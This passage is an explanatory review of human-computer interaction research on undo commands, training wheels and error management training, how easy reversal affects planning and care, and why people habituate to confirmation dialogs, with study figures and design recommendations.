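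In the second experiment, 24 people retouched photographs in Photoshop. Of the 102 undo episodes, 97 contained a usability problem. The participant had been deliberately experimenting to see what the program did in only two of the other five.

Only two of the 231 episodes were purposeful explorations, but much of this is due to the design of the experiments, so it is limited evidence against the idea that undo helps people explore. Participants had a fixed goal and fifteen minutes, after ten minutes of free play with the program. Akers and colleagues say that people may go back to explore design alternatives when the goal is less clearly specified. An episode in which someone tried an unfamiliar tool and was surprised by the result would also count as a usability problem, even though the person was exploring in the ordinary sense. The results do show that people who know what they want use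 undo overwhelmingly to recover from problems.

People often recover from mistakes without telling anyone. The researchers asked participants why they had not reported problems that an undo or erasure had revealed. In 30 of the 52 answers, participants blamed themselves rather than the software, and in another 16 they said the problem was too small to mention. Quick reversal apparently made these errors seem hardly worth reporting.

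In a further experiment with 48 Photoshop users, undo logs were worse than ordinary usability testing at revealing that someone had failed to find a feature, and possibly worse at revealing a poor strategy. Like undo itself, the logs catch slips better than mistakes, so a high rate of undoing doesn't mean that people are noticing their more serious errors.

People sometimes avoid going back even when they know it would help. PsyPost's news report *Scientists reveal a widespread but previously unidentified psychological phenomenon* describes experiments in which participants could choose a shorter route that required them to retrace steps they had just taken. Many preferred the longer one. In another task, participants who had listed ten words beginning with G could continue or switch to the letter T, which the researchers expected to be easier. Either way, they had thirty words left to write.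 The researchers varied only the description, telling some participants that switching meant discarding their work and starting over. People who dislike the feeling of losing progress may also hesitate to undo an hour of work on a wrong approach, however easy the command is, but this is a guess because none of these tasks involved an undo command.

### Blocking errors or encouraging them

Undo lets people reverse errors after they happen, but a designer could instead prevent errors, at least while people are learning. In *Training Wheels in a User Interface* (1984), John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers tried this with a commercial word processor, blocking the functions that typically got new users into trouble. The menus looked the same, but choosing a blocked function only displayed a message that it was unavailable.

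Beginners learned to type and print a letter, some with a "training wheels" version of the software that blocked certain errors and others with the full version. Those with the training wheels got started sooner and produced better work. As expected, they lost less time to the blocked errors, but they also lost less time to errors that were still possible.

Blocking some functions is a serious alternative to reversal for beginners, who often can't tell what went wrong and so can't judge whether undo has fixed it. However, someone must decide in advance which functions a learner doesn't need. That is feasible for someone writing a first letter, but much less feasible for an expert whose next task nobody can predict. Carroll and Carrithers compared blocking with the unrestricted program, not with a version built around easy reversal, so their experiment doesn't show whether blocking or easy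 reversal protects beginners better.

In error management training, trainees get little step-by-step guidance, explore the task for themselves, and hear from the trainer that errors are a useful part of learning. Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008). They compared this method with training that steers people away from errors or lets them explore without encouraging errors. On average, people who received error management training did better by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate difference.

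Breaking down the average helps reconcile the method with training wheels. The advantage appeared after training (0.56 standard deviations), not during it, and was much larger on new tasks that differed in structure from the training (0.80) than on similar ones (0.20). Preventing errors gets people through a first task quickly, while working through errors prepares them for unfamiliar tasks. Carroll and Carrithers mostly measured how quickly people got through a first task, whereas Keith and Frese found their largest effects on unfamiliar tasks.

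The training studies support the general idea that people learn by trying things that may go wrong, which easy reversal is supposed to permit. But trainees presumably learn something from working out what happened and how to repair it, and those who press undo and carry on may miss that lesson. Keith and Frese asked whether encouraging errors helps, not whether being able to undo them does.

### Stakes and a working undo

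Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from tasks in which errors did little harm. A bad route on the map lowered a score, a fallen tower wasted at most four minutes, and a wrong turn in the maze took seconds to correct. The SketchUp and Photoshop participants were working on exercises they would never need again. Etude's designers and Shneiderman were concerned with people who were afraid of destroying a file. No experiment described here put anything of that kind at risk, so undo may well reassure people more than these results suggest.

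The experiments also tested undo under favorable conditions. In the route, tower and maze tasks, the command worked whenever participants used it, and they usually noticed mistakes at once. Nobody discovered a bad move the next day, after building on it, or tried to undo an action that the command did not cover. The experiments therefore show what happens when people rightly believe they can go back, but not when that belief is false. The question of what happens when it is false also arises with AI agents given a rollback tool.

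Yoon and Myers found that 9.5% of programmers' returns to earlier code were selective, meaning that they reversed an earlier change while keeping later ones. The editor's ordinary undo command could not do this. These cases occurred about once per hour of editing.

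## Does undo make people less careful?

People who expect undo to work have less reason to check before they act. That does no harm as long as undo works, as it did throughout the route, tower and maze experiments. But Dix and colleagues argued in 1996 that when undo almost always works, people suffer some losses that they would never have suffered without undo.

### An undo that works 99% of the time

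The argument that undo makes people less careful starts from Shneiderman's claim that undo encourages freer exploration. People who explore more also do more things that need undoing. But undo commands often don't cover every action, and users who have come to rely on undo may not know which actions are left out. Some of their additional errors, which more careful users would not have made, will therefore be permanent.

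Dix and colleagues accept that an undo command that works 99% of the time may be better on balance than none. They claim only that it leads to some permanent errors that would not otherwise have happened, not that these outnumber the errors it repairs. The argument assumes that users don't know when undo will fail. If they knew, they could take care at those moments and relax the rest of the time. The harm comes from misplaced reliance on undo, where users act less carefully because they expect it to work and it then fails.

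Microsoft Word 5.1 had a gap of this kind. It could undo only the latest change to the text, but actions that didn't change the text, such as scrolling, did not prevent this. A writer who deleted a paragraph and then switched from normal view to page layout view could still undo the deletion. Switching to outline view instead disabled the undo command. People had no obvious reason to expect this, because they could edit and undo as usual within all three views. Changing styles and showing or hiding hidden text had similarly odd effects on undo.

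Other limits in Word 5.1 were easier to foresee. Undo could not reverse saving a file, or an edit once the writer had used print preview. Neither limit surprised Dix and colleagues, because saving and previewing work at a different level from ordinary editing. People are more likely to pause before a step that feels final, so a limit on undo does the most damage when users have no sign that it exists.

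Word 6 removed the problem with the outline view and let writers undo up to 100 commands. Dix and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A writer who has worked on a new document for some time notices an error, opens the menu of past commands and scrolls down to find the right place. The list scrolls by quickly, and when the writer releases the mouse, Word undoes everything and leaves a blank page. The redo button would bring the text back, but the writer accidentally presses the space bar first. Word treats the space as a new edit and clears the redo list, so up to 100 commands are lost for good.

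This accident can happen even if undo has not made anyone less careful, since the most cautious writer can touch the space bar by mistake. Undoing 100 commands at once is a powerful action, so a small slip while doing it can cause great damage. Dix and colleagues suggest that Word should ask for confirmation after a big undo, or offer a "this is it" button that people are unlikely to press by accident. An editor that keeps the undone commands, as Emacs does, needs neither safeguard.

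Mancini, Dix and Levialdi repeated the argument a year later in *Dealing with Undo* (1997) and connected it with predictability. They say that people feel in control when they know what state a system is in and what each action will do. Undo usually helps with this, but it can be unpredictable. If someone types a word, scrolls down and presses undo, the program might remove the word, scroll back, or do both. They conclude that the risk is higher in more powerful systems.

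Neither paper reports an experiment. The examples from Word show that such losses can happen, but not that they happen often or that people with undo take more risks.

### How many more errors can people afford?

Whether undo helps on balance depends on how many more errors people make when they have it. Let e₀ be the number of errors a person makes in a thousand actions without undo, and e₁ the number with undo. Let m be the share of errors that the person repairs by hand when there is no undo, and r the share that undo repairs. Without undo, e₀ × (1 − m) errors remain. With undo, e₁ × (1 − r) remain. Undo therefore leaves fewer unrepaired errors only if

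e₁ / e₀ < (1 − m) / (1 − r)

The left side is the person's number of errors with undo divided by their number without it, and the right side is the value at which undo stops helping.

Suppose, for illustration, that people repair 90% of their errors by hand and 99% with undo. They could then make up to ten times as many errors (0.1 / 0.01) before undo left them with more unrepaired errors than before. Someone who makes 20 errors in a thousand actions without undo repairs 18 and leaves 2. With undo, the same person would have to make 200 errors to leave 2 unrepaired.

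The limit falls quickly if undo is less reliable or if people are better at repairing errors by hand:

| Share repaired by hand (m) | Share repaired by undo (r) | Limit on e₁ / e₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 |

If undo repairs 95% of errors, people can make only twice as many errors before they lose its benefit. The formula slightly understates that benefit, because it treats every error that undo misses as permanent, when people could repair some of these by hand.

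A more serious weakness is that it averages over very different kinds of action. Imagine an office worker who, without undo, makes 950 errors while editing documents and 50 errors in messages to other people. By hand, the worker repairs 90% of the editing errors but none of the errors in messages, which have already gone out. Undo repairs 99% of the editing errors and, again, none of the messages. Now suppose that having undo makes the worker err twice as often in everything:

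| Kind of error | Errors without undo | Left unrepaired | Errors with undo | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 950 | 95 | 1,900 | 19 |
| Sent messages | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 2,000 | 119 |

Judged by the total, undo helps, because the worker errs only twice as often and the limit for this mix of errors is about 2.4. But wrong messages have also doubled. For messages, m and r are both zero, so the limit is 1 and any increase in errors is a loss. If a wrong message does more than about one and a half times as much harm as an unrepaired edit, the worker is worse off with undo. Sending a salary list to the wrong person could easily do that much harm.

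The example assumes that a worker who becomes less careful when editing also becomes less careful when sending messages. If the worker relaxes only while editing, wrong messages stay at 50, the total falls to 69, and undo is a clear gain. So to judge the argument, we need to know how much less careful undo makes people, and whether they also become less careful with actions that undo does not cover.

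### What people do when going back costs more

The best evidence on how undo affects planning comes from an experiment that made undo slower. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) started from the theory that people plan more when actions take more time or effort, and try things out more when actions are quick and easy. They gave people the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces move by sliding or jumping, and slowed down undo while leaving the other moves as they were. People planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Because nothing else changed, the experiment shows that quick undo leads people to plan less.

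O'Hara and Payne also tested a delay after every action, using the eight-puzzle, in which players slide eight tiles around a three-by-three frame to reach a given arrangement. When the system locked players out briefly after each move, they again planned more and needed fewer moves. A third experiment found the same effect outside puzzles, in an office administration task.

In 1998, the same two researchers had made each move in the eight-puzzle take more effort by requiring people to type a string of characters instead of pressing one key. Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, report that people needed fewer moves in that study too. Participants also paused longer between moves, and what they said while thinking aloud suggested more planning.

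*Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) used the same method with 72 students and gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The students moved ten coloured blocks around a sixteen-square grid to match a target pattern. Half of them made each move by pressing an arrow key, and the other half by typing a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer.

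| Average for each puzzle | Pressing a key | Typing a command |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Errors | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Time | 61 seconds | 97 seconds |

In this experiment, an error meant declaring the puzzle finished when the patterns did not match. Students with easy moves did this almost twice as often, which supports the idea that people check less when acting is easy. But they also finished much sooner, so whether planning or trying looks better depends on whether one counts moves or seconds. The errors did no lasting harm, because the students just had to go back and correct them.

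The experiment also shows that a more awkward interface doesn't always make people more careful. The researchers covered the target pattern for some students and imposed a delay each time a student uncovered it. These students looked at the pattern far less often than those who could always see it, made three times as many errors (0.19 per puzzle instead of 0.06) and needed more moves (42.4 instead of 38.0). Making people wait to see information they need discourages them from looking at it, whereas a delay before they act gives them time to think. Holst, Churchill and Gilmore (1997) had already argued in *Balloons, Boats and Ponies* that O'Hara and Payne's idea of cost was too broad, because it covered physical effort, mental effort and strategy, which may affect people differently.

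The length of a delay matters too. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, had twenty people solve a planning problem on JOSS, an early interactive computing system. Twelve were locked out of the computer for a set time after each batch of results. Those locked out for five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were so small that the exact times are unreliable.

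### Does caution carry over?

In *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, Knowles and Delaney (2005) increased the penalty for errors themselves. Students had to take three hobbits and three orcs across a river in a boat that holds two, without letting the orcs outnumber the hobbits on either bank. If a player tried a move that broke this rule, the program displayed a message and left everything as it was, so a forbidden move had almost no consequence, much like an action that one can undo at once. For half the design, however, the screen also went black after a forbidden move, and the player had to rate ten words for pleasantness, shown for three seconds each, before returning to the puzzle.

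In the second experiment, 81 students solved the puzzle twice. Those who never faced a penalty tried 6.48 forbidden moves on average, and those who had faced one on the first attempt tried 2.35. The number of permitted moves did not differ, so the penalty had not helped people find better routes. The students who had faced it seem to have checked more often whether a move was allowed before making it. In an earlier experiment with 64 students, the penalty reduced forbidden moves without measurably lengthening the time to a solution.

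Students who could break the rule without penalty did so about 2.8 times as often as those who were penalised. If undo multiplied errors by the same factor, it would be well worth having at a limit of 10, but not at the limit of 2.4 in the office worker example. The comparison is rough because facing a penalty is different from lacking undo. The number of forbidden moves also varied so widely among the unpenalised students that a few of them probably account for much of the average.

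The penalty's effect also lasted. On the second attempt, Knowles and Delaney told the students that there would be no more penalties, but those who had faced them continued to make few forbidden moves. In a third experiment, with 77 students, the effect carried over to a puzzle about removing unstable isotopes from a beaker, which had the same structure but looked different. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, Chambers (2006) reports that people in the 1998 eight-puzzle study who had learned with moves that took more effort also remained efficient after switching to easier ones.

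Caution can thus outlast the conditions that produced it. If carelessness can too, people who are used to undoing their edits might also become hasty with messages. But these studies did not show relaxed people staying relaxed when the stakes rose. Someone who edits freely may still slow down before pressing send, because the button is a familiar warning. As in the route and tower experiments, no undo command failed and nobody could lose anything of value. The experiments support the first step of the 1996 argument, that people with easy reversal plan less and try more, but they do not show that people lose more in their own work as a result.

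### Making actions final on purpose

If people think harder when they can't go back, a designer might want to remove undo where thought matters most. *Point of no Undo* (Rossmy, Terzimehić and colleagues, 2023) explores this idea through speculative design, which means building objects to provoke questions rather than to test products. The researchers say they are not judging whether reversible or irreversible interfaces are more usable. They built three objects and observed 16 to 20 people with each, recruited from the experimenters' personal circles and a university mailing list.

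One object was a music machine on which twenty people made melodies by dropping coloured discs into an upright grid, as in the game Four in a Row. In one version they could remove discs at any time, and in the other every disc stayed where it fell. In interviews about the irreversible version, six people praised its creative side, since they had to make something good out of the discs they had already dropped. Participants also mentioned six times that it made them think ahead. Some stepped back from the machine now and then to consider the whole pattern. Two people rejected the idea completely, and one of them was frustrated at not being able to change a note.

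Another object, SocialShredder, dealt with data that people give to social media companies. When a user likes a picture and then removes the like, the like disappears, but the company may still learn something from both actions, so the undo reverses only the part the user can see. To make the permanent part visible, the researchers took a Polaroid photograph of each of 16 participants and put it into a shredder, which cut off a little more every time the participant liked a picture. The median number of likes was 2.5 with the shredder and 27.5 without it, and 15 participants reported thinking longer about whether to like something.

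That is a large difference, but irreversibility is not the only possible cause. The shredder was loud and unexpected, and it destroyed a picture of the participant's own face. One person stopped after a single like because destroying the picture felt terrible. A permanent but silent consequence, such as a line in a company's database, would probably have had much less effect. The researchers built the device because people who know their data is hard to get back mostly carry on as before. Four participants kept liking pictures even after the shredder had finished.

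The third object was a walking robot that looked like an insect. Twenty people had to correct its course by scolding it, shining a bright light at it and finally breaking off one of its legs. Many hesitated to break the leg, and some felt sorry for the robot. The robot could not learn from any of this, so the study shows how people feel about doing permanent damage but not whether permanence improves their decisions.

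Users may dislike limits on undo in real products. Electron Dance, a website about games, quotes the designer of the puzzle game Wilderplace, who restricted how far players could undo. The designer concluded from players' comments that the limit had mostly made the game more stressful. With no room for error, players may also miss the satisfaction of feeling they have found a creative solution.

People can also learn to plan without losing the ability to go back. Chambers first tried to force planning by making people enter three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle, but this did not improve their performance and may have harmed it. Later experiments used a scoreboard to reward planning ahead and let people decide how far ahead to plan. In the last experiment, 51 students, all shown the scoreboard, each solved four problems that involved pouring water between jars to reach set amounts. They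 could restart a problem if it went wrong. Students who entered one move at a time solved 12 of 68 problems in the fewest possible moves, compared with 31 of 68 for those who could enter several moves together and 29 of 68 for those told to plan the whole solution in advance. The three groups took about the same time.

### When trying is the point

Defenders of undo can argue that the reduced planning it causes is not a fault, because one purpose of undo is to let people try things instead of working them out in their heads. The road builders in *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* also planned less when they had undo, but they got better results. They were judged on their final network, regardless of how many attempts it took, whereas O'Hara and Payne counted every move on the way to the solution.

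People who do less planning often make up for it while acting. Chambers reviews a 1999 experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues that used the Tower of London, a puzzle in which players move coloured discs between pegs to match a pattern. Older participants (average age 67) made more errors in their plans and planned 4.2 moves ahead, compared with 6.0 for younger participants (average age 21). Even so, the older group solved most of the later puzzles in about as few moves, apparently because they could see from the position of the discs what to do next. Across all twenty puzzles, the older group needed more moves, but the difference was not large.

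Expert players of the video game Tetris rotate falling pieces to see where they fit, instead of imagining the rotation. Researchers call this an epistemic action, one taken to learn something rather than to get closer to the goal. Neth and Payne (2002), in *Thinking by doing*, suggest that people solving a puzzle sometimes aim to learn about it rather than to solve it. If we count such moves as wasted, we will underrate undo.

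Holst and colleagues had 22 students play a game in which they helped three bears fetch honey from across a river. Half the students dragged the bears around a map. The others chose each move from lists of buttons on a separate screen and had to look up where everything was. The students who dragged the bears looked up information 1.4 times on average before their first move, compared with 12.3 times in the other group. They also made 7.2 moves before discovering that monsters in the river would steal the honey, compared with 1.3 in the other group. But the two groups got about equally far in the game, scoring 3.2 and 3.5 on a six-level scale. With eleven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

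Some students who used the button lists said they made moves to learn from the error messages. A log of their errors would therefore make them look careless when they were gathering information. Likewise, a writer who tries three fonts and undoes two has not made two errors. If e₁ in the formula counted every undone action, it would greatly exaggerate how careless undo makes people. It should count only results the person did not want and was not testing.

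This defence covers only actions that people can really take back. A writer can try out a font but can't try out sending a message. Matching care to the consequences of an error is sensible as long as people know the consequences, and people who wrongly rely on undo don't. A designer who can't make undo cover everything can still tell people, before they act, which actions are final. In Word 5.1 this information came too late, because the undo command became unavailable only after the writer had deleted the paragraph and changed the view.

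## Why do people stop reading confirmation dialogs, and what works better?

Interfaces usually use a confirmation dialog to warn people that an action is final, and hold the action until the user approves it. The dialog needs no saved copy or inverse command, so it is easy to build and can guard actions that undo does not cover. It works only if people read it, and experiments show that many stop reading after a few repetitions.

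### How an answer becomes a habit

Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide written for Windows 7 and not updated since, points out that a confirmation appears right after the user has asked for something, so unless they clicked by accident, they want to proceed. Users soon learn which confirmations are unnecessary and dismiss them as fast as they can, often without reading them.

People pay less attention to a message when they see it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain this with a theory of habituation from 1970. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a similar warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model, and if the two match, people rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. They pay attention again when a warning doesn't match. Their attention also partly recovers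 after a period without warnings.

Repetition also turns closing a window and clicking "OK" into one continuous gesture, as Aza Raskin describes in his A List Apart article. He thinks this habit is mostly useful because it spares people from thinking about trivial questions. But on the rare occasion when the answer should be no, they click "OK" before they have had time to think, so the dialog has only added a second click.

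Even people who read a dialog may not catch their error. Someone who has selected the wrong file believes it is the right one, so they will answer yes to "Delete this file?" The dialog helps only if it names the file and the person checks the name. Someone who has wrongly decided that a project is obsolete will confirm its deletion even after reading the name. A bare "Are you sure?" is most useful to people who didn't mean to delete anything and are surprised to see a dialog.

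### What repetition does to attention

Most of the experiments concern security and consent dialogs, so their evidence about deletion is indirect. In a security dialog, people must judge something they may know little about, such as whether a software publisher is genuine. In a deletion dialog, they mainly need to check that the computer is about to do what they intended. The evidence is still relevant because both are familiar boxes with a usual answer, and both may contain one detail that should change it.

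In the largest of these studies, *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that pointed to a voluntary choice made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to agree to a request. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell think years of such agreements had trained people to accept. That is plausible, but the habit had formed before the experiment, so they could not observe how repetition produced it.

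In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues got people into the habit of answering a dialog, then changed its text to see who would notice. They paid people recruited online to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes, and 872 finished. Each dialog contained a line that counted the dialogs answered so far, and only the "Yes" button worked. In most groups, after 150 seconds, the researchers enabled the "No" button and replaced the line with an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Anyone who read it could stop and still get full pay. With a plain dialog, only 14% pressed "No" at the first opportunity, and 61% never did.

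The researchers also tried several ways of drawing attention to the line. Some only made it more visible, while others kept "Yes" unavailable until the user had waited or done something:

| Design of the dialog | Pressed "No" at the first opportunity |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Line in yellow on black, like a hazard label | 15% |
| Highlight moves to the line, then a delay | 59% |
| User must move the mouse across the line | 58% |
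| User must retype the line | 73% |

Making the line more visible had almost no effect, but forcing people to pause or act had a large one. Still, about a quarter of the people who had to retype the line, which told them to press "No", then pressed "Yes". Some may have done so on purpose, since one participant reported continuing because the task was fun.

Everyone in this experiment had answered many dialogs, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore varied how many dialogs people answered before the line changed. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change threefold. With the two designs that made people swipe across the changed text or retype it, repetition did not reduce the share.

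Five years later, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the same software but tested only the plain and swipe designs. The table shows the share of participants who pressed "No" at the first opportunity in each study. It leaves out a group in the 2014 experiment that answered dialogs for 150 seconds. That group probably accounts for the rest of the threefold fall.

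| Dialogs answered before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In both studies, people answered faster and noticed the change less often as the plain dialog became familiar. In the 2014 study, the median time to answer fell from 10 seconds for the first dialog to 1.2 seconds for the twentieth. Swiping worked better than the plain dialog at every level in both studies, but in the 2019 study it lost about a third of its effect after twenty dialogs. Making people interact with the text therefore seems to slow habituation but doesn't always prevent it.

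These dialogs had no purpose outside the experiment, but another of the 2013 experiments used what looked like a Windows installation dialog. It appeared while 2,277 people thought they were reviewing online games, and it named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of letters. With a plain dialog, 63% of people installed the software when the publisher was Microsoft and 61% did when it was Miicr0s0ft. When people had to retype the publisher's name, the figures were 60% and 32%.

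Retyping made people read, but some still installed the software. Of the 31 who did so after retyping the suspicious name, 23 could later pick it out from a list. In earlier trials, people who recognised the misspelling and still went ahead often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

### Three weeks of warnings

Most people see far fewer than twenty dialogs in a few minutes of ordinary use, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told the students it was independent. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers instructed the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students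 had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started.

The students saw about five warnings a day. Those whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For the others, the store kept changing the look of the warning, for example with new colours or animations, and their refusal rate fell only to 76%. The students had learned the rule, so ignorance does not explain the decline. They refused more often after a day or more without warnings, but not by enough to make up for the overall decline.

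However, no harm came to students who accepted a risky app. Some may have paid attention and sensibly concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. Busse and colleagues tested what happens when people lose money for a wrong answer. In a second study, 1,236 people saw a dialog before each inspirational quotation. They were supposed to accept quotations signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum whenever they accepted an unknown signature. The researchers offered everyone the full amount afterward.

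The bonus reduced the share of wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points at 2.5 cents and by 14 points at 10 cents, compared with having no money at stake. But the share was 16 points higher among people who had first answered twenty dialogs with the plain design than among people who had answered one. The vast majority of those who lost money first did so at the earliest opportunity, right after the run of harmless dialogs. So having money at stake made people more careful but didn't stop habituation. As in the earlier experiments, answering dialogs was the participants' whole task, whereas in ordinary use a dialog interrupts something else people want to finish.

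### Habituation spreads to similar dialogs

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, under time pressure, on what seemed to be real websites. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a small notification showing their score. Each person saw one unexpected message, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed fourteen notifications.

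Four of the messages imitated those of the web browser Firefox. Two of them, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score notification. The other two, which were about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that could run code, looked different. The researchers reported odds ratios, from which the approximate share of people who clicked through each message follows:

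| Message | Looks like the score notification? | Shown first | Shown after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open spreadsheet | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |

Only the increases for the two similar messages were statistically significant, and the result for the extension request was borderline. The messages also differed in more than appearance. Almost everyone refused to save the program even when they saw that message first, perhaps because a download made no sense in the task. The experiment therefore supports the idea that habituation spreads through visual similarity, but does not fully isolate that effect.

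Tiredness could also explain why people clicked through more often after fifteen pictures. To check, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Tired or hurried people should have dismissed the duck faster after fifteen pictures than after one, but neither their response times nor their mouse speeds changed significantly, whereas participants answered the location request more than a second faster. The researchers concluded that habituation, not fatigue, caused the change, although they could not rule out that people had become absorbed in the task or had learned where to click.

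Consistency is a basic principle of interface design. If every dialog in a program has the same layout and the same button in the same place, users learn the program quickly, but they may also dismiss a rare and serious warning as if it were a routine notice. A notice that a file has finished copying can thus make people less likely to read a warning about erasing a disk.

### Fatigue or habituation

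Approving prompts without reading them is commonly called confirmation fatigue, which suggests that people are tired. Hospitals have a similar term, alert fatigue, for what happens when doctors and nurses dismiss too many computer warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues call the term poorly defined in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) and separate two possible causes. People may be overloaded by too much work or too many uninformative alerts, or desensitised by seeing the same alert too often. Lighter work would help with overload, but a rested doctor would still ignore an alert that has repeatedly been irrelevant.

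Most of those dismissals are correct, which may help keep the habit going. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) cites an estimate that staff in the United States dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly. The wrong dismissals led to an estimated 196,600 harmful events. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician describes reading an alert the first time and dismissing it the next day as irrelevant, without remembering which drugs it named.

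Evidence from the web also suggests that the frequency of prompts does not fully explain why people stop reading them. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) studied 563 people using a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with its own. For a week, half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and half at most once an hour. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. But this does not show that people were reading the banners, since both groups may already have been habituated to them.

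During that week of ordinary browsing, people closed 22% of the plainest banners without choosing anything, compared with 8% when the researchers had sent them to the websites. About half of the participants believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Habitually dismissing prompts is especially harmful when people are wrong about what dismissal does.

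### Never use a warning when you mean undo

Raskin's rule is "Never use a warning when you mean undo". He argues that people form habits whether they want to or not, so designers must expect wrong clicks and make them reversible. He also argues that louder warnings fail because they only make people want to get rid of them faster.

Raskin also objects to warnings designed so that people can't answer them out of habit. In the game Guild Wars, players who want to delete a character must type its name. Raskin says this makes people concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to lose their work. It is also annoying and slow, though he admits this matters little in Guild Wars because players rarely delete characters.

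The experiments support part of Raskin's argument. Yellow text had almost no effect, and some people copied out an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". But the results don't fit his claim that a warning people can't ignore is little better than an ordinary one. In 2013, 73% of those who had to retype the instruction followed it at once, compared with 14% of those who saw the plain dialog. Raskin offered no measurements, and his article was about people throwing away their own work, which can usually be undone.

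His view was not new. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, associated it with Raskin's father, Jef, in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), a post on the website Artima. Van Rossum wrote that there were several arguments against the view, especially in its extreme form, but did not list them. He agreed that many confirmations only interrupt people's thinking. He also praised Gmail's undo link for discarded drafts. The "Discard" button was next to "Save", so it was easy to hit by accident.

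A reader of A List Apart was trying to text someone, scrolled one option too far and deleted the contact. The phone offered neither a warning nor undo, and the reader concluded that even a warning is better than nothing. Raskin's rule is to build undo where possible, but it does not help with actions that designers cannot make reversible.

According to Microsoft's guide, a confirmation is most useful when people must make a real choice that they can't make later, and there is a good reason not to proceed that they might not know about. If users will choose the same answer about 98% of the time, Microsoft advises removing the confirmation, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. The guide lists undo as one alternative, but undo is not enough if users don't realise they have made a mistake, so the program should also make unwanted results obvious. For example, people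 who drop a file into the wrong folder should be able to see at once where it has gone.

When a confirmation is necessary, the guide recommends making people think before they answer. Users who have just chosen to uninstall a program are likely to click a button marked "Uninstall" immediately, while "Uninstall anyway" suggests that the message contains a reason to stop. The dialog must also contain the facts people need. The Windows XP dialog for replacing a file rounded the file sizes and did not show the contents, so users often could not tell whether the two files were the same. Windows Vista gave more detail and let users keep both files. Microsoft also advises against confirming every item in a bulk operation, because users can answer once for the whole group.

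### Making irreversible actions harder

Undo and confirmation suit different actions. The principle of commensurate effort is that actions that are hard to undo should be hard to do. Deleting a file in Windows usually needs no confirmation, because the file goes to the Recycle Bin, but a confirmation makes sense before deleting it permanently. If a program confirms both in the same way, people get used to dismissing the harmless dialog and learn to ignore the other one too.

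The best-known application of this principle is asking people to type the name of whatever they are about to delete. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find retyping annoying but thought it might be appropriate where mistakes are particularly severe. Typing the name makes people look at the detail that matters, so someone who means to delete a test database may notice the error when they have to type "customers". Typing a fixed word such as "DELETE" also takes effort, but the word is the same for every database, so people can learn to type it without looking. The experiments did not compare fixed words with names, but the designs that held up best under repetition all drew people's attention to the text that had changed.

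Making people retype a request can stop dangerous approvals, but it also deters harmless ones. In the second of the 2013 experiments, an online game asked for extra permissions on the player's computer. When the request was harmless, 57% of people with a plain dialog granted it, compared with 23% of those who had to retype it. When the game asked for access to all files, the figures were 51% and 7%. The retyping groups had only about thirty people each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

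For this reason, requiring effort makes most sense for rare actions. People took a median of 37 seconds to work out the swipe design the first time, but less than five seconds after practice. Even a few seconds each time would burden someone who deletes a hundred emails a day, but not someone who deletes a database once a year. People also have less opportunity to form a habit when they rarely perform an action.

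### What a prompt must catch to pay for itself

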